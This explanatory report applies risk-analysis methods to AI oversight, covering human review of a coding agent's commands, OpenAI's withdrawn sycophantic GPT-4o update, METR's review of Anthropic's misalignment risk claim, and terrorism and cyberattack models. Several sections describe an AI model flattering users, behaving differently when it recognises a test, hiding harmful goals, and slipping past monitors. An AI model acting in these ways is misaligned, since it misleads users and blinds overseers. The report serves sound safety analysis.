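Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. To separate this from ordinary inattention, Anthropic's experiment would have had to show some testers the same commands as the work of a human colleague. Chatrath and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This finding applies less directly to an approval step where either the person or the software can block a command. A careless person can't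 let through a command that the software blocks, but more commands could get through if the company relaxes the software because it is counting on the person.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach, so they are weak evidence that people catch dangerous steps more often when they review a plan. They do show that the same users don't approve everything they see.

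Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the approval prompts. A fault tree for a company where this happens needs a branch in which nobody reviews the command, and this branch is far more likely than the invented scaffold fault. If the coding agent's reviewers missed 20% of the harmful commands they reviewed, and a quarter of commands skipped review, 40% of harmful commands would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40).

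### Probabilities for the reviewer node

The coding agent's network already has an arrow from the command's difficulty to the reviewer's miss. The evidence above suggests five more causes of a miss. A company could study each one by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real prompts, as Anthropic did.

| Cause | Example of two states | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
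| Workload | Under 10 earlier prompts in the session, or 50 and over | Plant commands at random points in a session |
| Time | Normal day, or an hour before a deadline | Plant commands in both periods |
| Display | The command alone, or the command and the records it would change | Assign the two displays at random |
| Trust in the agent | The reviewer has or has not recently seen it make a mistake | Show an obvious mistake first to reviewers chosen at random |
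| Earlier checks | The prompt does or does not say that a check approved the command | Add or remove the label at random |

Hsu and colleagues' definition of oversight includes a level where an agent carries out several steps with human approval, and at that level the approver must see the specific resource that each action will affect. Testing approvers with planted commands could show whether this lowers the miss rate.

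The last row matters because Anthropic's testers reviewed the commands without seeing auto mode's verdict, so the dependence in their results comes from the commands themselves. A reviewer who reads "approved by the safety check" may look less closely, which would increase that dependence.

The dangerous commands that a company plants should be ones that the check misses, because reviewers in the coding agent's pipeline see only what the check lets through. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. At those rates, a company that planted a mixture of all kinds would overestimate its reviewers' catch rate more than twofold. It should also measure how often reviewers reject harmless commands, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything.

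The number of tests limits how detailed the network can be. Five causes with two states each give 32 combinations. If the true miss rate is 20%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted commands per combination, or 8,000 in total. Suppose the company has 20 reviewers who each handle 100 prompts a day, 250 days a year. If it plants one command in every 1,000 prompts, it gets 500 results a year, so 8,000 would take 16 years. With only two causes and four combinations, the company could measure each miss rate to within about seven points in one year. It could start with workload and the display, which it can change most easily, and add another cause once it has more data.

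Planting more commands would speed this up but might change how reviewers behave. With the earlier invented figures, about 1 in 10,000 of the prompts that reach the reviewer is harmful, so planting even one command per 1,000 prompts would make commands that look harmful about ten times as common. Reviewers may become more alert, which would lower their measured miss rate below what it was before the tests began. This is fine if they cannot tell planted commands from real ones, because the extra alertness also protects the database. But the company can use the lower miss rate in its network only while it keeps planting commands.

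## A release decision: OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reviewer in the coding pipeline judges one command at a time, whereas the few managers who decide to release a new version of a model affect every answer it gives afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation that month, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed with a longer one. Both are the company's own accounts, but in the second it is frank about the decision to launch.

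### How the update passed its tests

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model is updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of users, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides praising users, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

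The new model generally did well on prepared tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. The managers launched the model with good measurements in its favor and only this vague unease against it.

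The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### The release as a fault tree

The top event T is that a badly flattering update reaches the public. Write M for training that produces such a model, E for a miss by the prepared tests, U for a miss by the user trial, N for testers who notice nothing, and O for testers who notice something but whose managers launch anyway. Then

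T = M · E · U · (N + O)

The two minimal cut sets differ only in their last event, which in April 2025 was O. A fuller tree would put an "overruled" branch beside the prepared tests too, because OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches.

The gate under M is hard to quantify. OpenAI attributes the model's flattery to several changes acting in combination. A noisy-OR gate cannot represent that combined effect, so the analyst would need a probability for the combination itself.

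Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of updates are excessively flattering. The prepared tests always miss this, since none measures it. Testers sense a problem in 60% of cases, but managers overrule them half the time, so the testers' review fails to stop 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of these updates. If the user trial missed 20% of the flattering updates that reached it, 0.7% of all updates would reach the public with the fault. But users tend to like flattery, so the trial might miss 90%, which would raise the figure to 3.15%, more than four times as high.

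The user trial was a poor safeguard because it shared a cause with the fault. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked.

### The release as a Bayesian network

In a network, the type of update has arrows to the testers' reaction and to the result of the user trial. Suppose testers also feel uneasy about 15% of sound updates, and 80% of sound updates do well in the trial. Suppose too that the two reactions are independent once the type of update is fixed. The probability that the update is badly flattering then depends on what the managers believe about the trial:

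| Evidence | If 20% of flattering updates do well in the trial | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Testers are uneasy | 17% | 17% |
| Testers are uneasy and the trial goes well | 5% | 19% |

In the middle column, the good trial result cancels the warning. In the last column it slightly strengthens the warning, because a flattering model is more likely than a sound one to please the trial users. If releasing a bad update does ten times as much harm as delaying a good one, managers should hold back any update with more than a 10% chance of being bad. They would release this update based on the middle column's figures but delay it based on the last column's.

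The network also needs arrows from organizational variables to the launch decision, much as the anaesthesia model includes hospital policy. One variable is the weight managers give to qualitative warnings, and another is launch pressure, which could affect both that weight and the time available to build a new test. Suppose managers overrule vague warnings 80% of the time under high pressure and 20% under low pressure, and half of all releases are under high pressure. If managers overrule a vague warning, the probability that the release is under high pressure rises from 50% to 80%.

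That conclusion would be premature here. OpenAI attributes the launch to good results from users, not to a deadline. Managers who interpreted the trial as described in the middle column would have launched without any deadline pressure, so their decision is weak evidence of such pressure. An analyst who left the managers' trust in the trial out of the network would blame the schedule.

### What anyone could have known in April 2025

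One of these probabilities required no statistics. Anybody with the list of release tests could see that none of them measured sycophancy.

OpenAI could also have measured the bias of the user trial by training a deliberately flattering version of the model, giving it to a few consenting users alongside the normal one, and counting how often they preferred the flattering one. This is the same idea as planting dangerous commands among a reviewer's prompts.

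OpenAI could not have known the 5% figure. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and even if all five had been sound, they would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only a rate of bad updates above 45%. The company had only the same few releases from which to judge how often its testers' unease was justified. Estimating how managers would respond to a warning that contradicted good measurements would have required expert judgment, and the experts would have been the managers themselves or their colleagues.

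So the numbers in the first row of the table were guesses, but the launch decision depended on which column applied, and that could be tested by experiment.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, rejects the view that accidents are mainly chains of failures. In her theory, accidents arise from inadequate control and feedback, often while every component works as designed. The GPT-4o release fits this theory well, because it is hard to call any of the parts described here a failed component. Training raised the rewards it was meant to raise, and the trial correctly showed that users liked the model. The prepared tests measured what they were built to measure, and the testers passed on their unease.

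Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Second, the analyst maps which people, teams or programs control each process, what commands they give and what feedback they receive. Third, the analyst uses four standard questions to identify how each command could become unsafe. Finally, the analyst looks for the possible causes of each unsafe command.

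Here is how the four questions might apply to the GPT-4o release:

| How control can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act | Managers do not hold the update back when testers are uneasy |
| The action itself causes the hazard | Training rewards flattering answers because users approve of them |
| The action comes at the wrong time | OpenAI adds a sycophancy test only after the release |
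| The action lasts too long or too short a time | The reward reflects users' short-term reactions and misses how they feel later |

Mylius applied the method to a proposed set of safeguards around an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He concludes that it can find causes that expert workshops and informal discussion may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to companies' existing safety tests. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to developing an AI system as well as operating it, which suits the GPT-4o case because the problem began in training.

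The best evidence Mylius cites for STPA in software is a pilot at Google. It found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgment was made in hindsight, but the analysis took only two engineers working part-time for five months.

For GPT-4o, STPA has one clear advantage, which is that it leads the analyst to ask who enforces a rule and how they would know if the model broke it. The Model Spec already contained a rule that the model should not flatter users, but at the release stage nobody had a measurement of flattery, which largely explains the accident. OpenAI's remedies fit this account. It promised a sycophancy test and an optional early trial for volunteers, which supply feedback, and it allowed reviewers to block a launch on qualitative signals alone, which strengthens control.

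But STPA also depends on somebody naming the hazard. Mylius started with a list of 18 hazards, taken from a threat model that he assumed the company already had. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. For a system with 24 commands, a company has to answer 96 questions, and if half of the answers reveal a problem, it still has to decide which to fix first.

### Adding time to the model

A defender of fault trees can answer part of Leveson's objection with the old handbook's definition of a fault, which includes a part working properly at the wrong moment, even though the part has not failed. "The trial favors the flattering model" is therefore a valid basic event. The harder part of the objection is that people in an organization change their behavior in response to results, which creates feedback.

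A dynamic Bayesian network can represent this with one copy of each variable per release. Suppose managers at first heed half of all vague warnings, and become half as likely to heed the next one each time they overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong. With the earlier figures, a warning that accompanies a good user trial is right 19% of the time, so managers who overrule three in a row have a 53% chance of seeing no harm. If they see none, the chance that they heed the fourth warning falls to 6%, even if that warning is correct. A network without time steps would still put this chance at 50%.

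So a network can model a company that gradually stops listening to its testers. But five releases are far too few to estimate whether OpenAI was doing this, or how fast. OpenAI also changed its release process after the fifth or sixth release, which would have made any such estimate out of date.

A hybrid model uses a different method for each part of the problem. It might use a fault tree for the tests, a Bayesian network for the managers' decision and a simulation for the days after launch, when complaints arrive as more users receive the update. The simulation could compare rollout speeds. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of ChatGPT's users during the two days it watched for problems, about 5 million people would have been exposed instead of up to 500 million.

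The user trial casts doubt on that comparison. A small group had already used the new model, and their reactions had helped persuade OpenAI to launch it. A slower rollout would have protected people only if OpenAI had also looked for something other than approval. A simulation that assumed problems show up after two days of use, whatever the company measures, would have favored the slower rollout without accounting for that condition.

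Both replies therefore work for a feedback loop that somebody has already described. In this case, STPA looks better for finding the missing measurement. The network is better for working out that a good trial result should not have outweighed the testers' judgment, because a list of unsafe actions provides no way to weigh one piece of evidence against another.

### What one loss of $440 million can show

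*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) goes further and estimates how likely an accident was from the accident itself. Its example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On August 1, 2012, Knight installed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly exhausted its capital.

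Their formula for the expected loss from a decision is

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and S is the size of the loss. The formula is a short event tree with one safeguard, and it is sound under their assumptions. For Knight they set the automation level at 0.9, use the same number as the probability that a failure leads to harm, and take $500 million as the firm's estimated maximum exposure. Then they put the actual loss on the left-hand side:

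$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which they call near-certain failure for each deployment.

The left-hand side should be an average over all the deployments Knight might have made under the same conditions, most of which may have cost nothing, but the $440 million is the loss from only one of them. If 1% of deployments failed, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 million = $4.5 million, and Knight could still have lost $440 million that morning. The loss would have been the same size if the failure rate had been 1 in 10,000. The size of a loss is evidence about S but gives almost no information about how often F occurs.

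The result also fails simple checks. With a 98% chance of failure, ten software updates would have an expected cost of $4.4 billion, when one such loss nearly put the firm out of business. If the maximum exposure had been $450 million instead of $500 million, the same calculation would give a failure probability of 109%.

Knight's single failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate because Srivastava and Sah chose the case for its loss, and every deployment chosen that way has failed. To estimate P(F), an analyst must also count the deployments in which nothing happened. One such loss in 10,000 comparable deployments would suggest a rate of around 1 in 10,000, though anything from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000 would be compatible with it. Srivastava and Sah say later in the paper that testing their framework requires these counts, along with records of failures that somebody caught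 in time. They also concede that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight, which would violate their assumption that A does not affect P(F).

The error carries over into their advice. They estimate that better oversight, including a five-minute emergency stop, would have cut the expected loss by 83%, to $74 million. Only the dollar figure depends on P(F), though the percentage assumes a 15% chance of harm with the oversight in place. With their other numbers unchanged, oversight saves about $370 million per deployment if 98% of deployments fail, and $37,500 if 1 in 10,000 do. A firm deciding whether to spend the $1 million to $5 million a year they suggest would need to know which failure rate is closer to the truth.

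Similarly, the one withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that the path from user approval to release existed, but not whether OpenAI's process would let such an update through once in five releases or once in fifty.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

The flattery became obvious within days. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls this an evident failure. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence.) A hidden failure goes unnoticed until the failed part is needed. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for bad behavior can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because the model may learn to conceal the behavior. OpenAI's user trial was a mild case of this problem.

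A model that concealed harmful goals would be a hidden failure. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment is low. The company had previously rated this risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them than the published evidence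 suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic states its case as numbered claims with verbal probabilities. A crude quantitative model could multiply three of them. The percentages below are invented readings of the words:

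| Claim | Chance that it is wrong, cautious reading | Chance that it is wrong, optimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | 20% | 5% |
| Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 5% | 1% |
| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 40% | 25% |
| All three are wrong | 0.4% | 0.0125% |

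Two readers who accept the whole argument could thus reach estimates that differ by a factor of 32. Stating the numbers would have made this difference clear, and would also have shown where METR disagreed with the argument despite agreeing with its conclusion. A reviewer who gives little credit to the second and third rows, but still thinks the risk is low, must believe that the value in the first row is much smaller than either figure here. Anthropic and METR could then have debated that value.

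A network would add an arrow from the first row to the third, because a model that is good at acting covertly is also more likely to get past the monitoring. If mitigation failed 90% of the time against such a model, the cautious total would rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. The arrow matters more for the next model than for this one, because a sudden change in capabilities with scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument, would raise the probabilities in both rows together. It would also remove METR's reason for agreeing, at a time when the company most needed its safeguards to work.

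The numbers could not have supplied evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether models might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. A percentage in the second row would therefore be an opinion, and printing it to two decimal places could mislead readers, as the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study did.

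The third row differs, at least in part, because Anthropic can plant imitations of harmful behavior in its own systems and count how many its monitors miss. A measured miss rate could then replace METR's doubts about the monitoring, but it would hold only for the kinds of behavior Anthropic planted.

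## Intelligent attackers: the US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

A miss rate measured on planted examples is also a poor guide if someone is searching for whatever the monitors miss. Terrorism analysts ran into this problem after borrowing their methods from nuclear safety. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by how many people terrorists could be expected to kill with each. Battelle, the contractor that built the model, described the method as a "direct extension" of risk assessment for nuclear power plants, though without the fault trees, in briefing slides that DHS (2008) attached to a later rebuttal.

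### Terrorists' decisions as chance events

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the assessment. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes an event tree that followed an attack through 17 stages, starting with how often a group attacks, which of eight kinds of target it picks and which agent it uses. Twelve of the stages were the terrorists' decisions, and the other five were chances for the United States to intercept or detect the attack.

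The model treated every decision as a random event. Experts, most of them from Battelle, agreed on a probability for each option, which could depend on the options chosen at earlier stages. The full tree could have about a billion paths, so the analysts solved a separate tree for each agent. Even then, each agent needed more than 5,000 probabilities. The risk from an agent was

risk = P(terrorists choose the agent) × Σ P(path given the agent) × deaths on that path

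The committee objected mainly to the first factor and others like it. If scientists found an agent to be far deadlier than they had thought, the deaths in the formula would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose the agent would stay the same. The committee argued that the probability of each choice should be an output of the analysis, calculated from what the attackers want and can do. The experts' inputs also had a large effect on the ranking. By the committee's account, those inputs implied an 80% chance that terrorists would pick one of just three agents.

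Other objections concerned the arithmetic. Suppose terrorists who have carried out one successful attack keep attacking until someone stops them, and each further attack has a probability λ of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1 / (1 − λ), or 10 if λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula, 1 + λ / (1 + λ)², gives 1.25, and Battelle's replacement formula gives 91.

The analysts also repeated the calculation 500 times, each time drawing every probability at random from a range around the experts' figure. The committee showed that this was unnecessary for calculating the overall risk, which depends only on the average of each range. If an option's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the expected number of deaths is the same as if it were 20%.

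DHS then divided every agent's risk by the total for all 28, without publishing the total. If better detection and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. An official could use the figures to compare agents, but not to decide whether a defence was worth its cost.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) made 13 recommendations. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it. It also recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and react to them.

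### The defence of fixed probabilities

DHS (2008) replied that the analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they estimated the probabilities. It acknowledged only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that error had not affected the results. It also pointed out that the committee's alternatives assumed attackers who always know which choice will do the most damage, which even the US government could not always predict after years of modeling.

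The second reply is strong, but the first addresses only part of the objection. An analyst's estimate can account for how terrorists view the defences of 2006, but not for a vaccine stockpile that the government has yet to buy, and the assessment was supposed to help decide what to buy.

DHS also had two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, poll seven experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, among them Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who led the work on anaesthesia accidents. The other two wanted to add other methods without dropping these. But the experts were judging the methods in general and did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so the poll could not show whether DHS had used the methods well.

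In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and engineered systems. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already explained in their 2008 note that the analyst should estimate the probabilities for today's defences and estimate them again whenever the government considers a new defence. They also said that it is easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to put a probability on either.

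Re-estimating the probabilities would meet the committee's main objection. This is practical for a model with only a few probabilities, but much less so for one with over 5,000 per agent and dozens of defences to compare.

### Why protecting one target can make things worse

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued against the claim that terrorists and machines are alike in this respect. Neither side of the dispute was neutral, because Gerald Brown had served on the committee and Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS.

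Brown and Cox's main target was a formula that DHS and others used to set priorities:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given an attack) × loss from a successful attack

One problem is that the second factor depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose an attack on a site would succeed 90% of the time on the one day in ten when the site is poorly guarded, and 10% of the time on other days. An attack on a random day would succeed 18% of the time, but an attacker who waits for a poorly guarded day would succeed 90% of the time.

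Brown and Cox also invented records of two kinds of attack, A and B, by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Either group would succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who can't tell the two groups apart sees only the last row and concludes that A is four times as dangerous. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

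The attacker's skill is a shared cause of the choice of attack and its success, like the difficulty of a command in the coding agent's network. An analyst could add it as a variable with arrows to both, but the defender in the example has no record of it. Brown and Cox (2011) stress in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot base a probability on knowledge that only the attackers have.

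Attackers can also gain knowledge after the defender has made an estimate. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 by protecting against only one of the attacks, or to 200,000 by protecting against both. Since B looks better to the attacker, the obvious plan is to protect against B alone.

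But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will turn to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The probability of attack B is 100%, 60% or 42%, depending on what the attacker can investigate. Keeping the defender's analysis secret would not help, because the attacker does not need to see it.

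These examples prove that the formula can produce bad recommendations, but they don't show how often it does or that the 2006 ranking was wrong. DHS noted that a simpler analysis it ran in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the event tree, but both analyses could have been wrong about what terrorists would do.

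### One case calculated three ways

The committee proposed several models in which attackers make choices. The simplest keeps the event tree but replaces each random terrorist decision with the option with the highest expected damage. Another is the defender-attacker-defender model, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place.

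In an invented example, an attack on the port of North has a 50% chance of success and would cost $100 million if it succeeded, for an expected loss of $50 million. An attack on the port of South has the same chance of success but would cost $60 million, for an expected loss of $30 million. The defender can cut the chance of success to 10% at North alone, or to 25% at both ports. Experts say that 70% of attackers would choose North.

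A Bayesian network with fixed probabilities keeps the probability of an attack on North at 70% whatever the defender does. If the defender protects only North, the expected loss per attack is 0.7 × $10 million + 0.3 × $30 million = $16 million. In the attacker-choice model, the attacker sees that attacking North would now cause only $10 million of expected damage and attacks South instead, so the loss is $30 million.

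| Defence | Fixed probabilities | Attacker sees the defence and maximizes damage | Attacker's aims and knowledge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $44 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| North only | $16 million | $30 million | $24.4 million |
| Both ports | $22 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Protecting North is the best option under the fixed network, while protecting both ports is best under the attacker-choice model. The fixed network also predicts that protecting North will reduce losses by 64%, but the reduction against this attacker is 40%.

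The last column uses adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks developed. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and knows, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and adds up the results. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that this method drops standard game theory's assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other knows its own.

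Suppose there is an 80% chance that the attacker wants to do the most damage and a 20% chance that the attacker cares only about North, perhaps for its symbolic value. Suppose also that the attacker has a 90% chance of learning how the defender has spent the money. If the defender protects only North, the attacker goes to South with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The expected loss is 0.72 × $30 million + 0.28 × $10 million = $24.4 million, slightly less than if the defender protected both ports. If the attacker had a 95% chance of learning about the defence, protecting both would be slightly better.

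This method partly answers DHS's complaint about all-knowing attackers. It still relies on expert judgments of probability, but the analyst asks the experts about the attacker's aims and access to information, which are less likely to change when the defender moves a patrol boat. The probability of an attack on South rises from zero to 72% without the analyst asking the experts again.

When even these probabilities are too uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. That means protecting both ports, which limits the worst-case expected loss to $25 million.

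A Bayesian network can represent how an attacker chooses a target. The analyst draws arrows to the target from the defence, the attacker's aims and the attacker's knowledge, then fills in the target's probability table by working out the attacker's best choice for each combination of these. The 2006 assessment wrongly treated the attacker's choice as if it did not depend on the defence.

### Attackers who search for a miss

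The same distinction applies to the checks on an AI agent. A test on a fixed set of harmful actions measures an average. If p(x) is the share of action x in the set and m(x) is the probability that the checks miss it, the result is

average miss rate = Σ p(x) × m(x)

This is a reasonable estimate for accidents if the agent's own mistakes resemble the set. An attacker instead looks for an action with a high m(x), and the average is almost no guide to whether one exists. In Yang's tests, which involved no adaptive attacker, the rule filter and the Opus judge together missed 7 of 560 harmful actions, or 1.3%. An attacker who found one of those seven could keep using it, and if the checks gave the same result each time, their miss rate against that attacker would be 100%. Researchers have defeated many published defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one.

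A second check still helps because it makes the search longer. With those miss rates, an attacker trying harmful actions at random would need about 7 attempts on average to get past the filter alone and about 80 to get past both checks. If the company suspends an account after three blocked attempts, this attacker has less than a 4% chance of getting past both. That protection disappears if the attacker can practice on a private copy of the same checks and send only an action that has already passed.

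The company therefore has to estimate what share of attackers can practice, like the attacker in Brown and Cox's example who investigates a plan beforehand. Suppose 20% of attackers can practice and always succeed, and the rest have three random attempts each. About 23% of all attackers then succeed. Halving the checks' joint miss rate lowers this only to 21%, while halving the share who can practice lowers it to 13%.

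Attackers can also choose a different route. The National Academies' committee cited the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta, where security was minimal. Staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect the bag because they assumed staff in Malta already had. In an AI pipeline, one agent may similarly accept a file without checking it because it came from another agent inside the company.

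Suppose commands typed by the company's engineers pass through two checks, but commands from an internal reporting tool pass through only one. A third check on the engineers' commands would prevent some accidents but would not stop an attacker who can reach the reporting tool. The fault tree therefore needs separate events for a harmful command that the agent proposes by mistake and one that an attacker induces. The company can estimate the probability of the first from counts, but estimating the second requires a model of what attackers can reach and what they know about the checks.

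Standard methods for cybersecurity risk do not supply such a model. Jackson and colleagues describe the most mature of them, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which combines threat frequency, system vulnerability and the size of the loss. These are close to the three factors in the terrorism formula. Jackson and colleagues object that such frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable, and cannot represent AI capabilities that quickly make old weaknesses easier to exploit.

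### Models that recognize a test

An outside attacker makes a test result misleading by choosing unusual inputs. If a model can detect that it is being tested, the result can be wrong even for ordinary inputs, because the model may behave differently in deployment.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action on 1 task in 1,000 when it believes the task is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the company will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. If it also mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, the true rate on real tasks is 8 in 10,000, eight times the measured rate. Running more tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the measured rate but would not correct this error.

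Test recognition also complicates comparisons between versions of a model, because a newer version that does less harm in tests may be safer or may just be better at noticing tests. Suppose a company gives two versions the same simulated chance to attack another firm's software. The older one attacks in 20% of runs and suspects a test in 30%, while the newer one attacks in 6% and suspects a test in 70%. The attack rate has fallen by 70%. But if neither version attacks when it suspects a test, the rate in runs where the model suspects no test has fallen only from 29% to 20%, or by 30%.

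A simulation could also overestimate the attack rate, because a model that thinks it is in one may attack more freely, believing nobody will suffer. The company could check for this by telling the model, in randomly chosen runs, that the target is real. If the attack rate stayed the same in those runs, this explanation would become less likely, unless the model did not believe the claim.

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting the runs that mention one is an imperfect solution. If the newer version in the example mentioned only half of its suspicions, the company would find attacks in 9% of the runs that mention no test, although the rate is 20% in runs where the model suspects no test.

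In a Bayesian network, the analyst can add a variable for whether the model believes it is being tested, with an arrow from the setting (test or real work) and an arrow to the model's behavior. The company then has to estimate how often the model holds this belief in each setting, because it can't observe this directly. It can make the two settings harder to tell apart by copying real tasks, with their files and history, into an isolated system and testing the model there. It can also compare the rate of harmful actions in those tests with the rate its monitors find in real work. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be reassuring only if the monitors catch most harmful actions.

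## Probabilities from experts: nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Analysts cannot count cyberattacks that use an AI model that does not exist yet, so they have to ask experts for probabilities. SaferAI did this for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study it published in December 2025. The study presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateurs who redirect a company's invoice payments to state hackers who steal missile designs. For each, it estimates the annual damage without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could reliably solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

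### Four factors and nine steps

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per successful attack

In the study's most fully documented scenario, ransomware gangs of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data and encrypts its systems. It then demands money to unlock the systems and keep the data private.

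Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories. They kept only the categories where failure would stop the attack, and left out those whose effect other steps already covered, such as evading the company's defences. This left nine steps that can fail. Without AI, a gang has a 60% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of running its own code, and so on. Its chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%.

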